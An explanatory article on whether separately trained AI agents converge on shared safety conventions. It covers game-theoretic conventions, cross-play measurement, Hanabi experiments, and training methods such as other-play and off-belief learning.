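# Whether Independently Trained AI Agents Converge on Shared Safety Conventions Without Communication

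## What a shared safety convention is and how compatibility is measured

Some safe behaviour by AI agents depends on both parties following the same rule, such as which side to pass on, who yields at a junction, or what a warning signal means. Agents trained separately by different developers may learn different rules. Whether such agents are still compatible is a question for game theory, the philosophy of convention, and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment.

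One of the simplest cases is two robots meeting head-on in a corridor. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. The table adds illustrative scores to this example, with both robots receiving the same score. Left and right mean each robot's own left and right.

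| | Other swerves left | Other swerves right | Other slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swerve left** | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| **Swerve right** | −10 | 10 | 4 |
| **Slow down** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Two robots approaching each other in a corridor pass at full speed if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. If one swerves right and the other left, they end up in the same half of the corridor and crash. If either one slows down, they get past each other, but both lose time.

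This is a coordination game, in which the parties gain by making matching choices and there is more than one way to match. A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no party could gain by changing its own choice alone. Left with left and right with right are both equilibria, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. Slowing down together is also an equilibrium, but a weak one, since a robot whose partner slows gets 4 whatever it does. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), required at least two equilibria in which each party would do strictly worse by changing its choice alone. Without that condition, the parties could choose carelessly and still do fine.

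Actions can be compatible without being the same. Two robots that meet head-on and each swerve to their own right move in opposite directions when seen from above. In Lewis's example, the telephone system of Oberlin, Ohio, cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rang back while the other person waited. Yielding at a junction works the same way, with one party moving while the other waits.

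Lewis calls a regularity in a group's behaviour a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. For example, Americans drive on the right because other Americans do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's fuller version, which adds that these conditions are common knowledge and that some other rule could have served the same purpose. The group need never have agreed to follow the convention.

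The part about expectations fits software poorly, because a trained network can swerve right every time without containing anything that deserves to be called an expectation. Tyler Burge's amendment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, helps because it places a convention's arbitrariness in the situation and its history and doesn't require participants to know that an alternative exists. In that spirit, a convention is a regular way of acting that serves each party only because the others act that way too, where another way would have served as well or nearly so. A safety convention is one whose failure causes harm, such as a collision, a deadlock in which both parties wait for each other, or a misread warning.

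Slowing down is different because it yields 4 whether the other robot swerves left, swerves right or slows. An action like this, with an acceptable result whatever convention the partner follows, is a safe fallback. Lewis and Seumas Miller disagree about whether such an action could itself be a convention. Lewis thought that hunters who always catch rabbits separately, because they cannot count on each other for a stag hunt, have a convention of doing so. Miller replied that this is not a convention, because a hunter who catches rabbits alone has no preference about what the other hunter does. Miller's view is more useful for robots because it separates behaviour that is safe against any partner, such as having working brakes, from behaviour that is safe only when matched. Whether separately trained agents converge matters only for behaviour that must match. A fallback can substitute for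 convergence, but in the corridor it gives up 6 points per meeting.

The worse the possible accident, the stronger the evidence of a shared convention an agent needs before acting on it instead of taking the fallback. Suppose a robot's partner will certainly swerve, and will swerve right with probability *p*. Swerving right then earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, which beats the fallback's 4 only if *p* is above 0.7. If the payoff for a crash is −100 instead of −10, *p* has to exceed about 0.95. Lewis made the same calculation for people and concluded that the confidence someone needs before relying on a match depends on the payoffs, so a person who is 80 per cent confident may do better to hedge.

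### Scoring pairs of agents

Researchers measure compatibility by having agents do a task together and recording their score. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed so far. Training usually produces a joint policy, with one policy for each role in the task. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with its training partner. Cross-play means testing agents from separate training runs together, with no prior contact.

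Write J(A₁, B₂) for the average total score when agent A takes the first role and agent B the second. The roles may differ (one agent might signal while the other interprets), so the standard two-agent formula, which Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, use, averages over both assignments:

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

The self-play/cross-play gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. A large gap suggests that the agents rely on private conventions.

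Here is a worked case. Three developers each train a robot for a corridor where one robot carries a load and the other is empty. Robot A always swerves right and robot B always swerves left. Robot C slows down when loaded and swerves right when empty. With the payoffs above, the scores are:

| Loaded robot | Empty robot: A | Empty robot: B | Empty robot: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | −10 | 10 |
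| **B** | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| **C** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average (10 + 10 + 4) / 3 = 8. The cross-play score is ½(10 + 4) = 7 for A and C, ½(−10 + 4) = −3 for B and C, and −10 for A and B. The cross-play scores average −2, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 8 − (−2) = 10. Robot C has the lowest self-play score but the highest average cross-play score, so a developer who tested only in self-play would reject it first.

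Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that settle on left or right at random during training and crash in half of their meetings with robots from other training runs. With the same payoffs, these robots would average 10 in self-play and 0 in cross-play.

A gap of zero can mean several things. Three robots that always swerve right have no gap, and neither do three that always slow down, though the second group manages without a shared convention. Agents that are bad at the task have no gap either. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) collects results for the cooperative card game Yokai in which one established training method scores 0.0 in both self-play and cross-play on a version with imperfect memory. The gap therefore has to be reported alongside the self-play and cross-play averages.

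A large gap can also mislead, because it may come from poor training or from policies that break down in unfamiliar situations, rather than from clashing conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) show this in *OvercookedV2* with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob only has to read the bulb and there is nothing to coordinate. Agents trained in self-play still failed with partners they hadn't trained with, because each Bob had learned to respond only to the bulbs its own Alice lit during training.

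The same thing explained much of the gap in Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers had long used to test coordination. Gessler and colleagues still trained each agent with itself, but started its practice games from situations that had come up when agents from different training runs played together. The gap fell from 61 points to 8 in one kitchen layout, and from 104 to 44 in another. This method works well for diagnosing the gap, but it is less obviously a remedy for separate companies, since someone has to run the mixed games and share the resulting situations.

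Averages are also a problem for safety because a pair can score well despite rare crashes. Under the payoffs above, a pair of robots that passes cleanly 99 times in 100 and crashes once scores 9.8, which looks close to perfect. Whether one crash in a hundred meetings is tolerable depends on what crashes, which the mean score does not measure.

### How separate the agents are

"Independently trained" agents can differ a little or a lot. The smallest step away from self-play is a second training run with a different random seed, the number that determines the agent's starting weights and the chance events of its training. Larger steps are, in order, a different implementation of the same algorithm, a different algorithm, and a different developer with different data and aims.

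Even another seed can break coordination, as the swerving robots illustrate, but how much it matters varies. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents by one self-play method, with four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. They averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. Yet a published self-play bot used elsewhere in the paper scored 20.99 with bots that differed from it only in seed. The comparison is not clean, because the researchers had picked that bot for its good cross-play.

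One experiment directly tests whether agents that are compatible across seeds are also compatible across implementations. Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 implementations of other-play, a training method designed to stop agents from forming private conventions, and trained eight seeds of each on the game Yokai. They dropped the 11 implementations whose self-play scores were too low. Among the rest, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 in cross-play and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well inside the margin of error. This gives some support to the usual practice of testing only across seeds. But a single team produced all the variants by changing settings in one base algorithm, and the result covers only one game and one method, which was itself designed for compatibility. Engineers at rival firms who read the same specification may write implementations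 that differ in ways these variants did not cover.

Pairing agents trained by different algorithms is a harder test than pairing agents trained by the same algorithm with different seeds. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) uses both tests, calling the first inter-algorithm cross-play and the second intra-algorithm cross-play. A cross-play score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was used.

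These steps are harder to tell apart with language models. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, distinguish text agents, where the model picks each action from a written description, from code agents, where it writes a program that can play every role. They treat each generated program as the counterpart of one training run, so two programs from the same model are like two seeds, and programs from two companies' models are closer to the case of separate developers. For text agents, they count two copies of one model with the same prompt as self-play, even though the copies never practised together and may not match. Models from different companies are not necessarily very independent either, because large language models learn from much of the same public text. This could help them settle on the same focal points, the options that stand out and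 that each party expects the other to notice.

All the scores above assume that both agents receive the same reward, so each cell of the table needs only one number. If the agents have different aims, for example because one developer's robot is rewarded more for speed than the other's, each cell needs two numbers, and the developers may disagree about which match is best.

### What "without communication" rules out

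Most of this work addresses zero-shot coordination, a problem posed by Hu and colleagues. The goal is to train agents that succeed with unfamiliar partners at the first meeting, when developers may share a general method but not the trained policies. Their example was self-driving cars from several firms that meet in new traffic situations every day. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in order. The parties agree on a learning rule, each implements it alone without agreeing on random seeds, each trains without contact with the others, and the agents meet only after training.

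This excludes joint training, messages before the meeting, and records of the partner's past behavior. It allows developers to agree on a method that is not specific to any task, but this restriction is hard to enforce. If the method may contain anything at all, developers can include an arbitrary choice (in effect, "when in doubt, swerve right") that avoids the problem without solving it. Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter version in which developers may share high-level ideas but no seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the boundary between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

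Watching the partner act is a middle case. In the strict setting, an agent cannot retrain when it meets a stranger, but its policy can still respond to what it sees, and a good policy may include a way to settle on a convention during the encounter. For example, a robot might slow down, see which way the other one turns, and turn to the matching side. Agents can also convey information through actions inside the task, such as hints in Hanabi or a flashing light, but they cannot agree beforehand on what those actions mean. Ad hoc teamwork, a neighbouring field, goes further by having the agent learn its partner's habits as they interact, without assuming that the partner was built to be compatible.

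Chirra and colleagues relax the rule in a different way, by giving their agents the conventions for hints in Hanabi in plain language while still allowing no joint training. People who play Hanabi often agree on a published set of these conventions before a game, just as strangers playing pickup soccer agree on who goes in goal. Success under those terms is evidence that agents can follow a common rule, but not that they would have arrived at one on their own.

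### Why a good score is not enough

An agent needs a high cross-play score if it is to rely on a convention with strangers. Hu and colleagues argue that if agents from separate runs of a single method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with anyone else's agents, let alone with people. But Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play between seeds necessary but not sufficient for coordination with unseen partners, and Hayler and colleagues say the same of good results on their nine small test problems.

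A high cross-play score also doesn't show that a convention is safe, because the score reflects only what the designers wrote into the reward. Agents can match perfectly on a harmful practice. For example, two robots that always swerve right still earn 10 together when a person is standing on that side of the corridor, unless the designers included the person in the payoff table.

Lewis included such a case among his standard examples of convention. A few firms dominate a market and avoid agreeing on prices openly, because that would be an illegal conspiracy. Instead, they fall into the habit of following one firm's price changes. This meets the definition of a convention because each firm is content to follow as long as the others do, and a different price leader might have worked as well. Customers are not players in the game, so cross-play scores leave out their losses. Pricing agents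 of this kind would score high in every cell of a cross-play test, and a tester would need to measure what customers pay separately to notice that anything was wrong.

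## Why agents trained only with themselves adopt incompatible habits

When a robot trains only with a copy of itself, any slight preference for swerving to one side grows during training, so the two copies come to match. Chance determines which side that is, and the robot gets no practice with robots that swerve the other way.

Suppose for now that the robots in the corridor can only swerve left or right, and that both copies swerve right with probability *p*. They pass safely if both swerve right, which has probability *p*², or if both swerve left, which has probability (1 − *p*)². The chance of a match is therefore

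M(p) = p² + (1 − p)²

and its slope is 4*p* − 2. Many training methods nudge a policy in whatever direction raises its score, so they follow this slope. At exactly *p* = ½ the slope is zero and the copies match half the time, which is the worst they can do. Slightly above ½ the slope is positive and training pushes *p* up. Slightly below, it pushes *p* down. The push also gets stronger further from the middle. If each training step moves *p* by a tenth of the slope, a robot that starts at 0.51 reaches about 0.79 after ten steps and always swerves right after twelve. A robot that starts at 0.49 ends up always swerving left.

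The random seed determines which habit an agent initially favors. Both habits earn a perfect score in self-play, so the developer has no sign that the other one was just as likely.

If training is equally likely to teach a robot to swerve left or right, robots from two separate runs match on all of *n* independent habits of this kind with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 2 for one habit, 1 in 32 for five and 1 in 1,024 for ten. A bias shared by both runs makes a match more likely. If 90 per cent of runs ended in swerving right, two runs would match on that habit with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, even if their developers had no contact.

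### Hanabi and private codes

Much of the evidence on these habits comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earn a point for each card on a stack, so the maximum score is 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own.

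On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, a player points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and uses up one of eight shared tokens. The team regains a token by discarding a card or finishing a stack. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero (though some researchers count the points earned up to then).

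Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi: 8 from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and 4 from finished stacks. That is too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams use hints to convey more than their literal content. If a teammate points out your only red card for no obvious reason, it is probably ready to play, and even beginners make this inference in their first game.

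But a hint can also carry a meaning that nobody could work out. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) gives the example of a hint about an arbitrary colour meaning that the card in an arbitrary position is playable. In a two-player game, each hand has five cards, so there are 120 ways to assign each of the five colours to a different position. If two training runs each chose one of these codes at random, they would choose the same code 1 time in 120, and on average they would agree about only one colour.

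Self-play does produce arbitrary codes. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that agents trained on the card game Hanabi used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean "play your newest card", and the partner did so more than 80 per cent of the time. Conventions carried about 40 per cent of the information the agents conveyed. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so blue and green would have worked equally well. Swapping colours is a symmetry of the game, meaning a relabelling of its states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged.

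### The experiment of 2020

Agents that learn different codes of this kind play badly together. The twelve agents that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 23.97 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. Every pair played 10,000 games, and removing the worst agent raised the cross-play average only to 3.02, so a single bad agent does not explain the low score.

Hu and colleagues also checked how agents responded to each hint. One agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, but a partner from another run played its second card in response. If the second card doesn't fit, the team loses both the card and a life. Three such misunderstandings end the game, which helps explain why scores fell so sharply.

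Bard and colleagues had seen the same pattern a year earlier. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) reports that their agents scored 20 or more in self-play, but only 0 to 5 when paired with one another. One agent used colour hints to mark a card for discarding, while another used them to show which card to play.

### What differs between training runs

How far scores fall depends on what differs between the runs. The published bot that Hu and colleagues tested with human players lost only 3 points when paired with bots from other seeds, but they had picked it for its good cross-play, and other experiments had worse results. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* trained ten agents with each of three self-play algorithms, changing only the seed, and cross-play scores averaged 13.55, 7.70 and 14.12. Hu and colleagues got 2.52 with the algorithm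 that averaged 14.12 here, so varying the network design probably made the failure worse, although the training set-ups may have differed in other ways.

The same researchers then measured how often a new partner would choose the same action as an agent's training partner in the same situation. Across 900 pairings, scores rose almost linearly with this similarity (correlations of 0.874 to 0.905). This fits the explanation that agents fail with new partners because those partners have different habits.

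The training goal also affects how well separately trained agents work together. Hu and colleagues gave some agents a side task of predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, discardable or unknown. Their self-play score barely changed, at 24.09, but their cross-play score rose to 17.65 with the same mix of designs and seeds. The researchers think the side task encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally reveal.

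Separate runs can even converge on their own. Bard and colleagues found that agents trained with the Rainbow algorithm played nearly the same strategy in every run they examined. The agents mostly hinted ranks, typically to show that the newest card was playable. The researchers suggest that the runs converged because the agents remembered only the last action, which limited the codes they could develop, and because they failed so often early in training that every run may in effect have started from the same point. In the corridor, this would be like giving every robot the same initial tilt. However, the researchers inferred the agreement from the agents' play and did not test it by pairing agents from different runs. The best Rainbow agent also still did badly with agents trained by another algorithm.

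### Remedies that failed

Before settling on other-play, Hu and colleagues tried to prevent private codes by building agents in levels. The lowest level plays at random, so its moves carry no hidden meaning. The next level learns to play as well as possible with that random partner, and so on. When each level trained only with the one below, the best of ten levels scored 10.26 in self-play and 6.87 in cross-play. When each level trained with all those below it, the fifth and last level scored 7.22 in self-play and 2.04 in cross-play. Those five levels took several days to train, while ordinary self-play reached 23 points in under 20 hours.

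Hu and colleagues also trained two populations of four agents, pairing each agent only with members of its own population. Agents scored about 23.5 within their own population and about 20 with the other one. Hu and colleagues caution that these agents varied less than their original twelve, and that the two populations used colour hints in conflicting ways. The populations still scored well together because they seldom gave colour hints. Emergency signals are also rare, so a good average score could hide the same kind of conflict there.

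Hu and colleagues concluded that training in levels and training in populations must both fail when the best options are interchangeable. In their example, two players who cannot talk each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. A match scores 1 point on any of nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth. The first trained level plays with a random partner, so each of the nine levers averages 0.1 points and the tenth averages 0.09. That level settles on one of the nine by chance, and every level above copies its choice. If two developers use this method separately, their agents match 1 time in 9. Populations have the same problem because each settles on a lever independently.

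Training one agent against a large collection of finished self-play agents doesn't help either. None of its training partners ever pulls the 0.9 lever, so the best it can do is pick at random among the other nine, as Treutlein and colleagues point out. Two agents that both pulled the 0.9 lever would score 0.9 every time.

The corridor is an easier case because slowing down earns 4 whatever the partner does. A robot trained against equal numbers of left-swervers and right-swervers would average 0 by swerving either way, so it would slow down. Training in levels is less reliable even here. The first trained level would slow down, but any action earns 4 against a partner that slows, so the next level's choice is arbitrary again.

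Reasoning in levels later worked much better in Hanabi. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) first trained five levels one after another and reached 17.17 in cross-play, so the poor scores of 2020 were partly due to implementation. Their top level still depended on private codes. It scored 22.77 and lost all three lives in 0.4 per cent of games with the fourth level from its own run, but scored 17.04 and lost all three lives in about 20 per cent of games with fourth levels from other runs.

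Training all five levels at once raised the cross-play score to 22.14, and adding an agent that practised with every level raised it to 23.29. Cui and colleagues attribute the gains to partners that keep changing during training and act partly at random, which makes it hard to develop a code based on their moves. Even so, the added agent scored only about 17 with bots that used other hinting conventions. Simultaneous training would not solve the lever problem either, because the nine best levers would still be tied.

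### Keeping the choice random for longer

More randomness can also help ordinary self-play. Many training methods include an entropy bonus, a term that favours keeping an agent's choices unpredictable. In the corridor with only two options, suppose that a match is worth 1, a crash is worth 0, and each robot gets a bonus of α times the entropy of its choice. The slope becomes

4p − 2 − 2α ln(p / (1 − p))

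When α is above ½, this slope is positive when *p* is below ½ and negative when *p* is above ½, so *p* moves to ½ from any starting point and neither habit forms.

Robots that swerve at random are no use, but randomness in training also affects what they learn about slowing down. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) studies a game much like the corridor, with payoffs of 2 for a match, −2 for a clash and 1 for a safe third action. With a large enough bonus for randomness, agents in every training run gave the safe action the highest probability, so they were fully compatible if they always took their most probable action after training. The paper also proves that, for every cooperative task of this general type, training leads to the same policy from any starting point once the bonus exceeds some threshold.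 The proof covers an idealised form of training without neural networks, and it does not guarantee that the shared policy is a good one.

In Hanabi, the size of the bonus made a very large difference. Each pair of scores below comes from agents that differed only in random seed. The small bonus was 0.01, and the larger one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Larger bonus: self-play | Larger bonus: cross-play |
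|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, cross-play scores fall to nearly zero in larger groups. One reason may be that more runs have to agree. If each run is equally likely to settle on either of two habits, four players from separate runs all match only 1 time in 8. With the larger bonus, the two-player agents beat the previous best cross-play score of 24.30, which came from a method designed for coordination with strangers. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), self-play agents trained with a small bonus of 0.001 again did far worse in cross-play, with both two and four players.

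A larger bonus does not work everywhere. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) raised it as high as 100,000 in the Card Alignment Game without closing the gap. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap only with a bonus so large that the agents could no longer learn the game properly.

One reason appears in a small game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can send an on or off signal with no agreed meaning, show Bob the animal for a penalty, or end the game and take 1 point. With a penalty of 3, a suitable bonus leads every run to the best compatible solution, which is to show the animal and score 7. With a penalty of 8, showing the animal would still earn 2, but a bonus large enough to prevent private codes also makes Bob guess wrong too often during training,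 even after he has seen the animal. Alice therefore learns to end the game instead.

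## Training rules designed to make separate agents compatible

The advantage of a shared training rule is that the developers' agents should be compatible even in situations that nobody considered when the developers agreed on the rule. For example, two companies could agree to train with a large entropy bonus without discussing corridors or card games. A list of agreed actions, such as "swerve right", covers only the situations on the list.

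A training rule makes separate agents compatible only if it leads every developer to the same behaviour, or at least to behaviours that fit together. Self-play doesn't, because it often has many equally good solutions, and chance determines which one a training run reaches. Researchers have tried several ways to remove this element of chance, but each fails on at least one fairly small game.

### Other-play

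Hu and colleagues start from a game's symmetries. Imagine a robot in a square room with its goal in the centre. Mirroring the room from left to right changes nothing that matters, provided that the robot's "left" and "right" commands swap too. Formally, a symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling of states, actions and observations that satisfies three conditions for all states s and s′, actions a and observations o:

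P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

Here P is the probability of moving from s to s′, R is the reward, and O is the probability of an observation. Symmetries also apply to policies. If a robot always swerves right, its relabelled version always swerves left.

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play looks for the pair with the highest average score when a random symmetry relabels the partner:

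J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

The average runs over all the symmetries of the game, each equally likely.

The only relevant symmetry in the corridor is swapping left and right. Let *m* be the probability that a robot swerves in either direction. When both robots swerve, the random relabelling makes a clean pass (10) and a crash (−10) equally likely, so they average 0. Otherwise, at least one robot slows down and they get 4. The other-play score is therefore 4(1 − *m*²), which is highest when the robots never swerve. Separate developers who use other-play would all train robots that slow down.

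That result depends on the payoffs. If the designers had scored a crash as 0 instead of −10, swerving at random would score 5 on average, more than slowing down. Other-play would then produce robots that crash in half of their meetings.

In the lever game, where a match pays 1 on nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth, suppose an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and otherwise pulls one of the nine. Whichever of the nine it prefers, relabelling makes its partner equally likely to prefer any of them, so they match there one time in nine. The other-play score is

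0.9q² + (1 − q)² / 9

Guessing among the nine (*q* = 0) gives about 0.11. Always pulling the odd lever (*q* = 1) gives 0.9.

Defining the best policy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The formula has its lowest point near *q* = 0.11, and an agent that starts with equal odds on all ten levers has *q* = 0.1, just below that point. Small improvements would therefore lead it towards guessing among the nine. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, which used 30 seeds, the other-play agents nevertheless settled on the 0.9 lever.

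The training loop differs from self-play in only one respect:

1. At the start of each practice game, draw a random symmetry for each agent separately.
2. Translate everything an agent observes through its own symmetry, and translate its actions back before they take effect.
3. Play the game and update the agents from the shared reward, as in ordinary self-play.

Training in Hanabi used the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours, so when one agent hints "red", its partner may see "blue". A private code in which red means "play your newest card" would get through only one time in five, so training stops rewarding that code.

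Hu and colleagues also argued that other-play is the best rule developers could share. If a task comes without labels, a learning rule cannot distinguish a policy from its relabelled versions, so it must be equally likely to produce any of them. Each agent therefore meets a randomly relabelled partner whichever rule the developers use, and other-play maximises the score under those conditions. If one developer uses other-play, the other cannot do better by switching.

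### Other-play in Hanabi

When Hu and colleagues repeated their twelve-agent experiment with other-play, the average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed at about 24. For agents also trained to predict which cards were playable, other-play raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07. The agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, and scores fell as the networks became more complex.

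The size of the benefit depends heavily on the underlying algorithm. *Expected Return Symmetries* reports that other-play with all 120 colour rearrangements raised cross-play scores only from 4.02 to 8.61 in one experiment.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent, without knowing anything about either. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that luck with the cards would affect both agents equally.

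| | Other-play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games in which the team lost all three lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which this agent scored higher | 15 | 3 |

They tied on the other two decks. The difference is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.004), although it comes from only 20 games with each agent and compares only two particular agents. The other-play agent also had the side task and came from a newer training set-up, so other-play may not account for all of the difference. These teams lost all their lives in nearly half their games, which makes them unreliable even though they kept the points they had already earned.

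Relabelling the colours doesn't eliminate every private code. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and rearranging the colours doesn't change that code because every colour has the same meaning. Another agent could use any colour hint to mean "keep this card", and the two would misunderstand each other's colour hints every time.

### When other-play has several best answers

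The surviving codes point to a gap in the argument that other-play is the best possible rule. The argument assumes that other-play has one best policy, or that all of its best policies work together. Treutlein and colleagues showed that neither has to be true, using a game small enough to work out by hand.

Two agents play two rounds with two levers. In each round they get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

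In the first round nothing distinguishes the levers, so the agents pull at random and average 0. If they pull different levers, one of them should switch, but their positions are mirror images and nothing determines which one. They therefore pull at random again and average 0. If they pull the same lever, they can now tell the levers apart because they have used only one of them. They can then both repeat or both switch, and either plan is certain to earn 1.

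Both plans are worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and no policy does better under other-play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always choose different levers after a match, and their average is −0.5. Relabelling the levers doesn't help, because a symmetry applies to the whole game, so a policy of repeating still repeats when the levers swap names.

Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs of agents with other-play. The agents learned one plan in 50.94 per cent of the runs and the other in 49.06 per cent. Agents from different runs scored −0.03 on average when paired, as expected if chance decided between the plans.

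With ten levers the problem disappears, because agents that match can still repeat their choice but can no longer coordinate on switching when there are nine other levers. *Expected Return Symmetries* points out that three levers also work well. Agents that match repeat their choice, and agents that miss both move to the one lever that neither has pulled, so they match a third of the time in the first round and always in the second. Unfortunately, the hard case is two options, which includes choices such as left or right and go or wait.

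Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain why the plain other-play agents in Hanabi scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play. Training may instead have failed to find the best policies. The code for "play your fifth card" fits their explanation but doesn't rule out a training failure.

#### Breaking the tie

Treutlein and colleagues also proposed a fix in which each developer trains several policies with other-play, ranks them with a function that all developers share, and deploys the highest-ranked one. They proved that this is an optimal solution to the label-free problem that Hu and colleagues had described informally.

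The ranking must not depend on labels, so the researchers renumbered the levers in each game's record by order of first appearance, starting from 0. A neural network with fixed random weights then turned each record into a number, and the researchers ranked each policy by its average number over many games.

| Policies each developer trains | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
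| 4 | 0.48 |
| 8 or more | 0.50 |

A developer needs several policies because the favoured plan may not appear in the first few. With two policies, the chance that at least one follows the favoured plan is ¾. Two developers then deploy the same plan with probability (¾)² + (¼)² = 0.625, which gives an expected score of about 0.13, close to the measured 0.14.

But the shared function is itself an arbitrary convention, like agreeing to swerve right, because the developers must all choose the same random network. People would probably find it more natural to repeat a choice that had just worked, yet only 4 of the 20 random networks that Treutlein and colleagues tried ranked repeating above switching. They concluded that the label-free problem was the wrong target, since its optimal solution depends on the kind of arbitrary convention that zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out.

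This is a serious objection to other-play as a theory of how agents could converge without any arbitrary agreement. It matters less to a group of companies willing to make a small arbitrary agreement, such as using the same published function to break ties. A single function could work for many tasks, including ones that don't exist yet, and Treutlein and colleagues accept that a central authority could recommend one.

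Their second example is harder to repair this way. They added a third lever and a third round in which only the first agent has a task, so the two agents are now distinguishable. The best other-play policies use that difference to decide who changes levers after a miss. Half of them make the first agent change and half make the second, and nothing in the game favours either choice. The researchers think sensible agents would choose at random here, as they do when they are indistinguishable. No tie-breaker can select that random policy, because it isn't among the best other-play policies.

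### Off-belief learning

Other-play also requires someone to list the symmetries of the task. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement and instead changes how agents interpret one another's actions. An agent trained this way treats its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, π₀, but expects its partner to follow the new policy, π₁, from now on.

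If the reference policy plays at random, an agent can infer nothing from past actions about what its partner knew. A hint that a card is green then means only that the card is green. Hints are still worth giving because the partner will use the literal information well.

The 2021 paper illustrates this with a version of the cat-and-dog game. Alice can signal with a light or show Bob the animal, which subtracts 5 points, and Bob can take 0.5 points instead of guessing.

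If the light is on, Bob still thinks a cat and a dog are equally likely, because a random Alice would turn it on equally often for either. A guess would score 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Turning on the light is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, ending the game is worth 1, and showing Bob the animal is worth 10 − 5 = 5, because he will then guess correctly. In all ten training runs, the agents learned to have Alice show Bob the animal, and every pairing of agents scored 5. Self-play agents used the light as a private code and scored 10 or −10 depending on their partner.

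Training in levels, which Hu and colleagues tried in 2020, fails here because the first-level agent acts as if its partner will keep playing at random. Showing the animal to a partner who guesses at random would reduce the reward by 5 without improving the guess, so the agent ends the game instead.

In general, an agent that has seen history *h* chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

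exp( Q(a | h) / T )

where Q is the expected score if π₀ made all the past moves and π₁ will make all the future ones. The temperature T is a positive number, and the lower it is, the more consistently the agent takes the best action. The paper proves that each reference policy and temperature lead to exactly one π₁.

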